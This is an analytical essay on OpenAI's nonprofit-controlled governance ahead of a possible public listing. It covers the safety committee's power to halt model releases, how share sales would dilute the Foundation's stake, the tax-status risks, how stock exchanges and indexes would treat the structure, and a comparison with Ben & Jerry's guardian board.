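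The appointment met only the minimum in number, but Christiano also joined the SSC and is openly worried about the technology. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The SSC had four members in November 2025: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four remain, three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board.

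The minimum of two Foundation-only directors does not rise as the board grows. If OpenAI recruits more directors for their public-market experience and puts them on both boards, as it did in July, the two will be a smaller minority.

### A halted release in the week before results

Suppose OpenAI is a listed company. The week before it reports quarterly results, the SSC tells managers to hold back a model that analysts expect to bring in much of the next year's growth.

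The committee has the power to do this. It doesn't have to show that the model crosses a risk threshold, but its reason has to come from the mission, and the date of the results is irrelevant. Members would break the safety clause if they privately agreed to wait until Friday to protect the share price, just as they would if they approved a dangerous model for revenue.

Altman could object, but as chief executive he has no power to overrule the SSC. OpenAI Group's board could not properly overrule it either. The contract is supposed to give the SSC the right to approve or refuse, and the safety clause also binds the company's directors when they decide how to respond.

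If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. Firing the chief executive would be harder because bylaws from October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), citing an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk. With eight such directors, that means six votes. The Foundation could get around this by replacing directors first, but that would take time, and the model would already be out.

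The full board of the Foundation is in a stronger position to undo the halt, because the SSC is its committee. A board can generally change who sits on its committees and what they may do. The Foundation must give California advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum has no equivalent rule for replacing the committee's members. It also doesn't settle whether the full board may reverse a single SSC decision, though the 2024 consent might. Directors who wanted the model released would need a reason based on the mission. They might argue, for example, that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Most of the voters would also be directors of the company that was about to report its results.

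Stockholders would have no vote on the halt. A two-thirds majority of them could later remove some of the company's directors, but this would not release the model. Stockholders also have no say over who sits on the Foundation's board or the SSC.

The company would still have to report on Thursday. How it describes its prospects is not obviously a safety issue, so its directors could probably consider stockholders' interests when deciding what to say, and when deciding whether to raise prices to make up the lost revenue. If they proposed to save money by cutting the team that tests models for danger, the safety clause should apply again.

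### What the states can enforce and what OpenAI has yet to answer

The attorneys general are the main outside check on the Foundation's board. In the halted-release case, they could step in if the directors reversed the SSC for commercial reasons. According to Not For Private Gain, they could also act if the SSC itself failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. Their authority comes from charity law and the agreements, and it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI Group is publicly listed. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

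California is already using its powers. In September 2026 the Attorney General's office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The review also reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on their safety incidents, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings ahead of the IPO. The California investigation bears most directly on nonprofit control because it could establish what the SSC knew before the break-in, and so whether the committee's oversight worked while OpenAI was still private.

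Paragraph 17 also requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI Group to confirm in the first report that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive an IPO. It also asked for the contract's wording on "safety and security" and for the 2024 consent. OpenAI had not yet published the report. Paragraph 17 does not require it to cover any of these subjects.

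The S-1 should settle the question about Class N stock, and it may also settle the one about the SSC. Companies have to attach their material contracts to an S-1, and OpenAI would find it hard to leave out a contract that lets another organization's committee block OpenAI's main product, though it might be able to redact parts.

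## How share sales would shrink the Foundation's stake

The Foundation's economic stake is less secure than its Class N stock. It shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares to other people, and an IPO would probably be a very large sale. The size of the reduction follows from a formula:

new stake = old stake × (1 − money raised ÷ company's value after the raise)

Suppose OpenAI is worth $940 billion and raises $60 billion. The new cash brings its value to $1 trillion, and the new investors own $60 billion of that, or 6%. The earlier owners share the other 94%, so each keeps 94% of its old percentage, and a 26% stake becomes 24.4%.

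The sale would not make the Foundation poorer, because 26% of $940 billion and 24.4% of $1 trillion are both about $244 billion. It would lose money only if OpenAI sold the new shares too cheaply. If the price jumped 20% on the first day, the new investors would hold stock worth $72 billion after paying $60 billion. The $12 billion difference would come from the earlier owners, including about $3 billion from the Foundation.

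### What the Foundation owns now

OpenAI last published a figure for the Foundation's stake in October 2025, when it was 26%. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain calculates that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. This is the best public estimate, but the true figure could be lower because OpenAI may also have issued shares to employees or to the owners of companies it bought.

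The *New York Times* obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, the first since the recapitalization, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of that year the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI, which is consistent with a 26% stake in a company worth about $540 billion. It also reported $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Together, these holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

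OpenAI's autumn funding round would lower the Foundation's percentage stake only slightly. If investors put in the full $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would drop from 22.3% to 21.9%, while its value would rise to about $274 billion.

### New shares and the Foundation's own sales

The Foundation can also sell shares it owns. Such a sale leaves the total number of shares unchanged, so the stake falls by the amount sold divided by the company's value. Selling $25 billion of shares in a $1 trillion company reduces the stake by 2.5 percentage points and gives the Foundation $25 billion in cash.

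The table applies both kinds of sale to the official figure and to the estimate, using unrounded numbers.

| Step | Starting from the official 26% | Starting from the estimated 22.3% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises $60 billion and is worth $1 trillion afterwards | 24.4% | 20.9% |
| The Foundation then sells $25 billion of its own shares | 21.9% | 18.4% |

The Foundation has pledged an initial $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI declined to say when it would spend the money. To keep the pledge, the Foundation will almost certainly have to sell shares or borrow against them. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends while it is losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

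The Foundation's grants have so far been too small to affect its stake much. It gave about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI Foundation Becomes the Largest US Charity by Assets* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Selling shares to raise the full $1 billion would have reduced the Foundation's stake by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

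The other reason to sell is to diversify. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, wants the Foundation to spread its money more widely in case AI valuations collapse. A public market for the shares would make that much easier. The Foundation could sell some shares in the offering, but if it signed the usual lock-up, it would have to wait about six months to sell more.

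A gift of shares to the government could also shrink the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company hasn't said whose shares it would give. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall from an estimated 22.3% to 21.2%. If all the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 17.3%, and the other investors' stakes wouldn't change.

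### Who decides and who pays

None of these transactions affects the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the Foundation could sell its whole economic stake and still control the board. (With 18.4% of the shares, though, it would need allies holding almost 15% to block the removal of a director.)

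As the Foundation's stake shrinks, other owners bear more of the cost of its decisions. Suppose the SSC halts a release and OpenAI's value falls by $100 billion. The Foundation would lose $26 billion with a 26% stake, $18.4 billion with an 18.4% stake, and $2 billion if it had sold down to 2%, and the other owners would bear the rest of the loss.

In an ordinary company, investors worry that a controller with a small stake will enrich itself at their expense. A charity could also use its control to give up profits for its mission, and public shareholders would bear most of the cost. Aguilar and Bracy, members of EyesOnOpenAI, expect ordinary investors to suffer when profit conflicts with the charity's obligations, and they want the SEC to make OpenAI disclose that risk. But shareholders who buy after proper disclosure have accepted the arrangement and can pay less for their shares to account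 for it.

### What could raise the stake again

The warrant could reverse some of the dilution, but only if the share price rises more than tenfold. If its 15-year term began with the recapitalization, this could not happen before late 2040. According to OpenAI, the Foundation receives more shares the further the price is above the warrant's price threshold when the warrant expires.

Companies often settle a warrant by giving the holder shares worth only the gain over the set price. If OpenAI's works this way and the set price is exactly ten times the October 2025 share price, the Foundation would receive nothing if the shares reached only that price. At 11 times the October 2025 price it would receive one-eleventh of the shares the warrant covers, and at 20 times it would receive half.

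The condition applies to the price of one share, so when new shares are issued, the company's total value has to grow more than tenfold to meet it. If the March round increased the number of shares by about 17%, as the 22.3% estimate implies, the company would now have to be worth about $5.8 trillion for the share price to be tenfold, compared with $5 trillion under the share count at the recapitalization. Every later sale of new shares raises that figure.

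How much of the stake the warrant would restore depends on how many shares it covers, which has not been disclosed. To go from 18.4% back to 26%, the Foundation would need new shares equal to about 10% of those already outstanding. If the share price rose tenfold, these new shares would be worth more than $600 billion, and issuing them would dilute the other shareholders. The number of shares can't be worked out from the $26.8 billion of share rights in the tax filing, which IT Home describes as warrants, because any estimate of a warrant's current value depends heavily on assumptions about how likely it is to pay off.

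Aguilar and Bracy argue that a court or regulator could also order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value in the recapitalization. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the board on the deal. No court has ordered such a transfer, but buyers in an IPO would take on the risk of one.

### Tax rules that could force sales

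Federal tax law divides charities into public charities, which depend on broad support, and private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. If it became a private foundation, two rules could force it to sell shares.

The payout rule requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year. For a stake worth $190 billion, that is $9.5 billion, compared with the $1 billion or more that the Foundation planned in March to spend over the next year. Without dividends or other income, it would have to sell or give away about 5% of its shares every year, whatever their price. A 22.3% stake would shrink to about 13% in ten years, even if OpenAI issued no new shares.

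The other rule generally bars a private foundation and its insiders, such as managers and major donors, from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the tax agency's guidance. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party controls the company, but the Foundation controls OpenAI. If each ordinary share counted equally, the Foundation could comply by selling about 2.3% of OpenAI, or $19 billion of stock at the March valuation.

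However, Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. By that measure, the Class N stock could count as all of OpenAI's voting stock, and the Foundation would be over the limit even if it sold every ordinary share. The rule would then threaten the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The Foundation's best defense would probably be an exception for businesses that directly carry out a charity's purpose. Its 2024 tax return already lists OpenAI products, including the video model Sora, among its accomplishments.

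Neither rule applies now, because the Foundation is a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as one after the recapitalization, and the Chronicle also describes it as one. The evidence on how comfortably it qualifies is older and comes from OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Under the test used in that return, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public. The Foundation reported 86.75%, down from 98.78% the year before.

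These percentages are based on very small sums. From 2020 to 2024 the Foundation counted $7.7 million in donations and $1.2 million in interest and similar income. About $14 million more in interest or dividends would have taken donations below one-third of the total. The test excludes profits from selling capital assets, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares without failing it. But interest on the proceeds counts, and $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $40 million a year.

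The Foundation could therefore lose its status as a public charity by diversifying. If it sold $25 billion of shares and put the money in bonds paying 4%, it would earn $1 billion a year in interest and need about $500 million a year in qualifying donations to pass the test. Most of a very large gift from one person wouldn't qualify, because the test excludes the part of each donor's giving that exceeds 2% of total support. Under a fallback test, the minimum is 10% and the charity's circumstances also count. The Foundation could also keep its interest income low by giving the money away soon after each sale. It would still need tax advice before a large sale, and Congress or the tax agency could change the rules.

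### Whether a smaller stake would help safety

OpenAI presents the Foundation's large stake as an advantage. Taylor argued at the recapitalization that when OpenAI does well, the stake is worth more and the Foundation can fund more charitable work. A large owner also has a reason to keep the company healthy, and OpenAI could do little for the mission if it went bankrupt.

Safety decisions can move the price of OpenAI's shares, which make up nearly all of the Foundation's wealth. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper, or 19 years of grants at $1 billion a year. Its directors would not lose that money personally, so they would face less pressure than an owner or an employee with shares. But they would still have to weigh a safety risk that is hard to measure against a loss they could see in the share price.

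The safety clause does not entirely remove this conflict. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on the most natural reading the company's directors must ignore the value of its shares too. But the Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director could argue that $19 billion less for medical research is a loss to the mission. The Foundation's own directors could make the same argument when they sit on the SSC. A large stake could therefore allow the share price to influence a decision that is supposed to be about the mission alone.

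Dilution would still leave almost all the Foundation's wealth in OpenAI. After a $60 billion offering at a $1 trillion valuation, the Foundation would own a smaller percentage of the company, but its shares would be worth as much as before. Selling shares to pay for grants would reduce the amount at risk but leave most of its remaining assets in OpenAI. Only selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere would give it substantial wealth that didn't depend on the company. If the Foundation owned an estimated 22.3% before the offering, its shares would be worth about $209 billion afterward. If it then moved $25 billion into other investments, 88% of that wealth would still be in OpenAI. To reduce that share to half, it would have to sell about $105 billion of stock, more than the $85 billion that SpaceX raised in its IPO.

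The warrant would have the opposite effect. It pays nothing unless the share price has risen more than tenfold, and the Foundation loses the same amount on it whether OpenAI collapses or just grows too slowly. Its holder therefore gains from bets that could make the company enormously valuable, even if they also make failure more likely. The warrant's 15-year term does make a three-month delay matter less.

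A charity with little money in OpenAI would be freer to order an expensive safety measure. It would also lose less if the measure proved unnecessary, so it might pay less attention to whether the business could survive it. The greater freedom seems worth having for safety decisions, since the safety clause already requires directors to disregard stockholders' losses. That freedom would be most useful if the Foundation sold shares on a schedule fixed well in advance. A charity about to sell $25 billion of stock has a strong reason to want a high price that month. If its directors knew of an unannounced safety halt, selling before the public learned of it could also break insider-trading law.

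## Whether exchanges and stock indexes would accept the structure

OpenAI would most likely list on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq, and either would almost certainly accept a company with directors appointed by a charity. Both already list companies whose public shareholders have little say over the board. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went public on the NYSE in 2017 by selling shares with no votes.

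A stock index such as the S&P 500 is a list of shares that investment funds copy, so inclusion brings a company buyers. Most of the large indexes could also take OpenAI under their own rules, though some would make it wait, and one provider's rule on votes held by public shareholders might keep it out.

### What a controlled company can skip

A listed company must normally have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on the committees that nominate board members and set executives' pay. NYSE rules let a controlled company skip all three requirements, and Nasdaq has an equivalent exemption. Under the NYSE rules, a company is controlled if an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power to elect directors, regardless of the holder's economic stake. The Foundation alone chooses OpenAI Group's directors, so the company should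 qualify even if the Foundation sold every ordinary share it owns.

A controlled company still needs an audit committee of at least three independent directors, an internal audit function, and shareholder votes on plans that pay staff in shares. A newly listed company has a year to complete the committee. The SEC rule behind the committee requirement bars people affiliated with the company, except those whose only tie to an affiliate is a seat on its board, so directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards could serve on the committee.

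OpenAI may not need the exemption. Of the nine people who sit on both boards, only Altman runs the company, and five independent directors would be a majority. The board decides who is independent, and it can count a director as independent only if it finds that the director has no material relationship with the company, directly or through another organization. For the two bank chief executives who joined in July, it would have to consider how much business their banks do with OpenAI.

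The exemption would not override the restructuring agreements either. Where those agreements require an independent committee, OpenAI must have one even if the exchange does not require it. The attorneys general, rather than the exchange, would have to enforce that requirement.

The exchanges' test of independence also has little to do with safety. A director with no ties to OpenAI's managers can pass it and still care mainly about the share price. The exchanges do not require a safety committee, and the SSC belongs to the board of the Foundation, which would not be a listed company.

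### Why control has to be settled before the listing

The exchanges' rule on voting rights matters more for the Foundation. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule against companies reducing the voting rights of their existing public shareholders. A federal court struck it down two years later because the SEC had exceeded its authority. The exchanges then wrote a similar policy, which the SEC approved in its *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994).

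Under this policy, a listed company cannot disproportionately reduce or restrict its public shareholders' votes, or create a new class of stock with more votes than the existing ones. A company can have unequal classes if it sets them up by the time of its IPO, because it has no public shareholders yet who could lose voting power, and people who buy later know the voting terms.

The policy would not block the Class N stock, because that stock has existed since October 2025. But the policy protects only holders of publicly traded stock, and the Foundation's special shares would not trade. After a listing, OpenAI could weaken the Foundation's control if the Foundation consented, but could not easily strengthen that control.

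If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock in the IPO to get a better price and regretted it two years later, NYSE policy could limit how much control it regained. In a 1996 ruling, the NYSE explained that an investor in a listed company can generally receive board seats roughly in proportion to its equity. The Foundation, with about 21% of the shares, could therefore expect two seats on a board of nine. The NYSE made an exception in that ruling for a company in financial distress, which had contacted more than 95 potential investors and received one offer. The investor could elect most of the board, but only for five years and only while it held at least 20% of the votes. According to Securities Law Blog, an agreement that gives an investor a say over directors should also end that right if the investor's stake falls below a set minimum. The Foundation's present right over directors has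 no time limit or minimum stake.

If the Foundation also wanted to abolish the stockholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, or raise the threshold, it would be much safer to do so before the IPO. Afterwards, the exchange would probably treat either change as a reduction in public stockholders' voting rights.

Ordinary controllers come into conflict with the policy because their control shrinks as the company issues shares. In 1999 a shareholder with about 56% of the votes wanted more high-vote stock to stay above 50% while the company paid for acquisitions with new shares. The NYSE refused because the main purpose was to entrench that shareholder. LexBlog describes a pension fund's lawsuit over a newer scheme, in which a voting trust would keep a controller's votes at 55% while the controller sold down its stake. The Foundation needs no such device because its control does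 not shrink in this way.

### How the indexes reacted to Snap

Snap's offering made unequal votes a problem for index providers, because funds that copied an index would have had to buy shares with no votes. Later in 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting companies with more than one class of shares to the S&P 500, but let existing members such as Alphabet stay. FTSE Russell required the public to hold more than 5% of a company's voting rights. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, considered giving companies with unequal voting rights less weight.

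MSCI decided in 2018 to keep companies with unequal voting rights in its main indexes at full weight, and offered a separate series of indexes that took voting rights into account. S&P dropped its ban in 2023, but FTSE Russell kept its 5% minimum.

The arguments in 2026 were about size instead. Several private companies were large enough to rank among the biggest in the market on their first day of trading, but would sell only a small part of their shares to the public. BNN Bloomberg's (2026) main example was SpaceX, which planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 4% of the company at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. SpaceX also pushed for early entry to the indexes while keeping strong founder control.

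Nasdaq changed the rules of its Nasdaq-100 index from May 1 (Nasdaq, 2026). A new company that ranks among the index's 40 largest can now join after 15 trading days instead of waiting at least three months. Nasdaq also dropped the requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be free to trade (its float), which SpaceX would not have met if only the shares it sold had counted. A company with a small float now enters with a weight based on at most three times the value of that float. Some investors objected that an index should keep a link between a company's weight and the shares people can trade. Nasdaq (2026) replied that no such link had existed for companies with a small float, and that the change would create one.

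In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) asked investors whether to halve the 12-month waiting period for the S&P 500 and whether to waive the profit and float requirements for the largest companies. It rejected all these changes in June (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), while FTSE Russell joined Nasdaq in making entry faster. S&P did relax the float rule for its much broader total-market indexes.

SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 under the new rules, and Anthropic will follow on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Nasdaq ranks a new company on its seventh day of trading. Anthropic's seventh day was also the last trading day of November, when Nasdaq ranks every company for the index's annual review, so Anthropic will enter with that review. The company cannot join the S&P 500 before November 2027.

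### Which indexes could include OpenAI

The table assumes that OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 at a value of $1 trillion, that it sells 6% of its shares, and that the shares sold carry no vote in electing directors. For FTSE Russell and MSCI, it uses the requirements in force at the start of 2026, except for FTSE Russell's faster entry.

| Index | Votes the public must have | Profit | Minimum float | Waiting time | Could it include OpenAI? |
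|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | None | In the latest quarter, and over the last four combined | 10% | 12 months | Not before 2028, and only if profitable |
| S&P Total Market | None | None | 10%, or a float of high enough value | Fast entry soon after listing | Yes |
| Nasdaq-100 | None | None | None, but a small float limits the weight | 15 trading days | Yes, if it lists on Nasdaq |
| Russell US indexes | More than 5% | None | 5% | Shortened in 2026 | Depends on which votes count |
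| MSCI USA | None | None | 15%, with exceptions for very large companies | About 10 trading days for very large companies | Probably |

OpenAI's lack of profit is the main obstacle to its joining the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) measures profit as net income under US accounting rules, and OpenAI is losing more than $10 billion a quarter. It could therefore stay out of the index for years after a listing, for reasons unrelated to the Foundation.

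The total-market index is much easier to enter. A 6% float would be below the normal 10% minimum, but S&P now also accepts a company whose float is worth at least a tenth as much as the index's 100th-largest company. A $60 billion float would qualify unless the 100th-largest company were worth more than $600 billion.

Whether OpenAI would meet FTSE Russell's requirement depends on what counts as a voting right. OpenAI's stockholders can vote to remove directors, and Delaware law normally gives voting stock a say on mergers. If those votes count, OpenAI could pass the 5% test even though public shareholders can't appoint directors. If FTSE Russell counted only votes to elect directors, the public would have 0% and OpenAI would be ineligible. OpenAI could fix that by letting public shareholders elect a director or two, but the Foundation would have to approve the change in writing and would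 lose its sole power to appoint directors.

OpenAI's choice of exchange also matters, because only companies listed on Nasdaq can join the Nasdaq-100.

### Buyers who have to hold the shares

More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). These funds may buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, of which Invesco QQQ alone would buy about $4.5 billion.

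Nasdaq (2026) explains its new rules using the example of a company much like a listed OpenAI, worth $1 trillion with a float of $60 billion. The index counts three times the float, or $180 billion, which would have given the company a weight of about 1% in March 2026. If funds with $600 billion in assets track the index, they have to buy $6 billion of the shares, a tenth of the float. With $800 billion in assets, they would need $8 billion, or about 13% of the float.

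Index funds would hold more of the company after the lock-up. Once the float passes a third of the shares, the index counts the full value of all listed shares, which would make OpenAI's weight more than five times as large. Employees and investors other than Microsoft probably own enough shares for the float to pass that level. Index funds would then be buying at about the time insiders could first sell, which might soften the price drop that often follows a lock-up.

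A fund that tracks an index has to hold a company's shares for as long as the company stays in the index, even if the fund's managers dislike the company's decisions. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halted a release and investors were furious, these managers could complain but couldn't sell the shares.

The Foundation has less reason to give up its Class N stock for a better price if index funds have to buy the shares anyway. However, index funds would not stop the share price from falling after a safety decision. In Nasdaq's example, the holders of the other nine-tenths of the float could still sell within minutes. The price might even move further than it would without index funds, since fewer shares would be available to trade.

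### Whether the Foundation's control should expire

Large investors have long objected to unequal voting rights, partly because their index funds cannot avoid buying the shares. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked both exchanges to require companies with unequal voting rights to move to one vote per share within seven years of listing, unless the shareholders of each class voted to extend the arrangement. Neither exchange adopted the proposal.

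The investors argue that people who buy into a founder's company accept weaker votes because they trust the founder's judgment. That judgment may get worse, or the business may outgrow it, and founders can sell most of their shares while keeping control. Other shareholders then bear the losses from the founder's mistakes but cannot remove the founder.

Some investors would end control when the controller's stake becomes too small, rather than on a set date. When the exchanges proposed their voting policy in 1994, a Houston firefighters' pension fund objected that it was too weak. The fund wanted holders of low-vote shares to elect at least a quarter of the board, and to vote on the remaining seats too whenever the high-vote class made up less than 12.5% of the company's equity. The SEC decided the law didn't require such safeguards, reasoning that investors in a company with unequal classes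 know about the structure and accept it.

If OpenAI listed in 2027, a seven-year limit would end the Foundation's control in 2034, about six years before the warrant's term is due to end. The Foundation's defenders can reply that its control is meant to last, because it doesn't depend on one person's talent, the Foundation can replace its directors, and the mission has no end date. They can add that the most dangerous AI systems may come after 2034, when a safety committee that had lost its power could do little about them.

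This reply deals well with the worry about aging founders, but less well with the worry about accountability. A founder with a large stake at least loses money on bad decisions. The Foundation's directors don't, no shareholder elects them, and most of them also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. If they did the job badly, outsiders would have to rely on the attorneys general to intervene. That is a reason for stronger outside supervision of the Foundation. An expiry date would instead hand the board to shareholders, who have a financial interest in safety decisions.

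A limit based on the Foundation's stake would also force it to choose between controlling OpenAI and becoming less dependent on the company's share price. After a $60 billion offering, the Foundation would own an estimated 20.9% of OpenAI, well above the 12.5% threshold that the Houston fund proposed. If it then sold enough shares to have half its wealth outside the company, it would own about 10.5% and lose its exclusive control of the board.

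## How investors could press a board they do not elect

Public shareholders in OpenAI would bear most of the cost of a safety delay, but they would have no vote on who could order one. Suppose the SSC postpones a model and OpenAI's value falls by $50 billion. The Foundation, which is estimated to own about 22%, would lose $11 billion, and the other owners would lose $39 billion. Those owners could not replace the directors, but they could press them in other ways, some of which already work on a private company.

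### Control that exceeds ownership

Most research on this gap concerns companies run by founders or families. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) explains that a controller with a small stake lacks two reasons to be careful. Shareholders cannot dismiss the controller, as they can dismiss managers when ownership is scattered, and the controller bears little of the loss from a bad decision, whereas a majority owner bears most of it.

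In their model, a controller chooses between two projects, one of which gives the controller a private gain equal to 3% of that project's value. A controller who owns half the company will choose that project unless the other is worth over 3% more. For a controller who owns a tenth, the threshold is 27%.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, reduced the problem to a simple rule. A controller profits from a harmful decision when

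private gain > controller's stake × fall in the company's value

The rule also applies to a safety delay, with the benefit to the mission in place of the private gain. If a delay reduced the company's value by $50 billion, a Foundation with a 22% stake would bear $11 billion of the loss, so it would gain from the delay if it valued the extra safety at more than that. With a 5% stake, the threshold would be $2.5 billion. For a charity that owned the whole company, it would be the full $50 billion.

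In the standard theory, the controller keeps the private gain, such as a high salary or a favorable deal with another of its businesses, whereas the benefit of a safety delay goes to the public. A delay that cost shareholders $50 billion and prevented $60 billion of damage to other people would be worthwhile, but an owner who cared only about profit would refuse it. The Foundation could order that delay, but it could also order one that prevented only $20 billion of damage at the same cost to shareholders.

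The safety clause goes further. If it requires directors to ignore all stockholders' losses, including the Foundation's, they must decide as if the Foundation's stake were zero. Any real gain in safety could then justify a delay, however much it cost investors. The mission still sets some limit on delay, because the people who would benefit from the model also have to wait for it.

This theory implies that investors should worry that the Foundation will be too cautious with their money, though critics of OpenAI more often worry that it will not be cautious enough.

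### Directors who can override investors

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that both worries are justified. The two Harvard legal scholars study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors to pursue a social mission. They describe these guardians as "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". This description is a little too strong for OpenAI, because two attorneys general can intervene, though Fried and Reiter doubt that the states have the will or means to do so effectively.

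Critics usually say that guardians do too little because investors, founders and employees with shares wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Nobody can write an incentive contract for "benefiting humanity", and investors cannot dismiss a guardian who does the job badly. Guardians might therefore harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They have found three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

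Their evidence from OpenAI is the attempt to fire Altman. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Worries about safety apparently played a part. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit arm, pressed for his return and offered to hire him and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. When an executive told the directors that they could not let the company die, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board gave in five days after the firing. All but one of the directors who had remained after the firing left, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later founded competing companies.

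Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Fried and Reiter wrote, before Anthropic's listing, the trustees appointed four of its seven directors. A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic had not disclosed how large that supermajority had to be. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They think it makes a crisis less likely, but accept that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

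Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the people who left OpenAI, did not give their own companies guardians. Fried and Reiter expect little trouble at OpenAI soon, because its present directors were presumably picked to behave differently from the old ones and because holding OpenAI back would achieve less when it has strong competitors. They expect the risk to grow over the decades, as new people take over the board and circumstances change.

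### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it accepted an 11-member board of which it chose only two members. The other nine seats belonged to independent directors, who elected their own colleagues and successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. By the board's account, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

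Ben & Jerry's independent directors wanted to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement saying Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The directors publicly disowned that line.

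Investors then put pressure on Unilever. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in 2022. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion very quickly, according to Fried and Reiter. Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, so neither figure isolates the boycott's effect.

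In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors, who had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, then moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

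Magnum went further than Unilever had. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two corporate appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

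### How well the comparison fits

Unilever could bypass the independent directors because it controlled the chief executive, the money and the assets. OpenAI's public shareholders would control none of these. The Foundation appoints the directors who control them, and its approval rights would make it hard to copy either the transfer of the Israeli rights or Magnum's term limit. OpenAI's investors could still sell their shares, as funds did earlier in the Unilever dispute, or lobby the chief executive, as an activist did.

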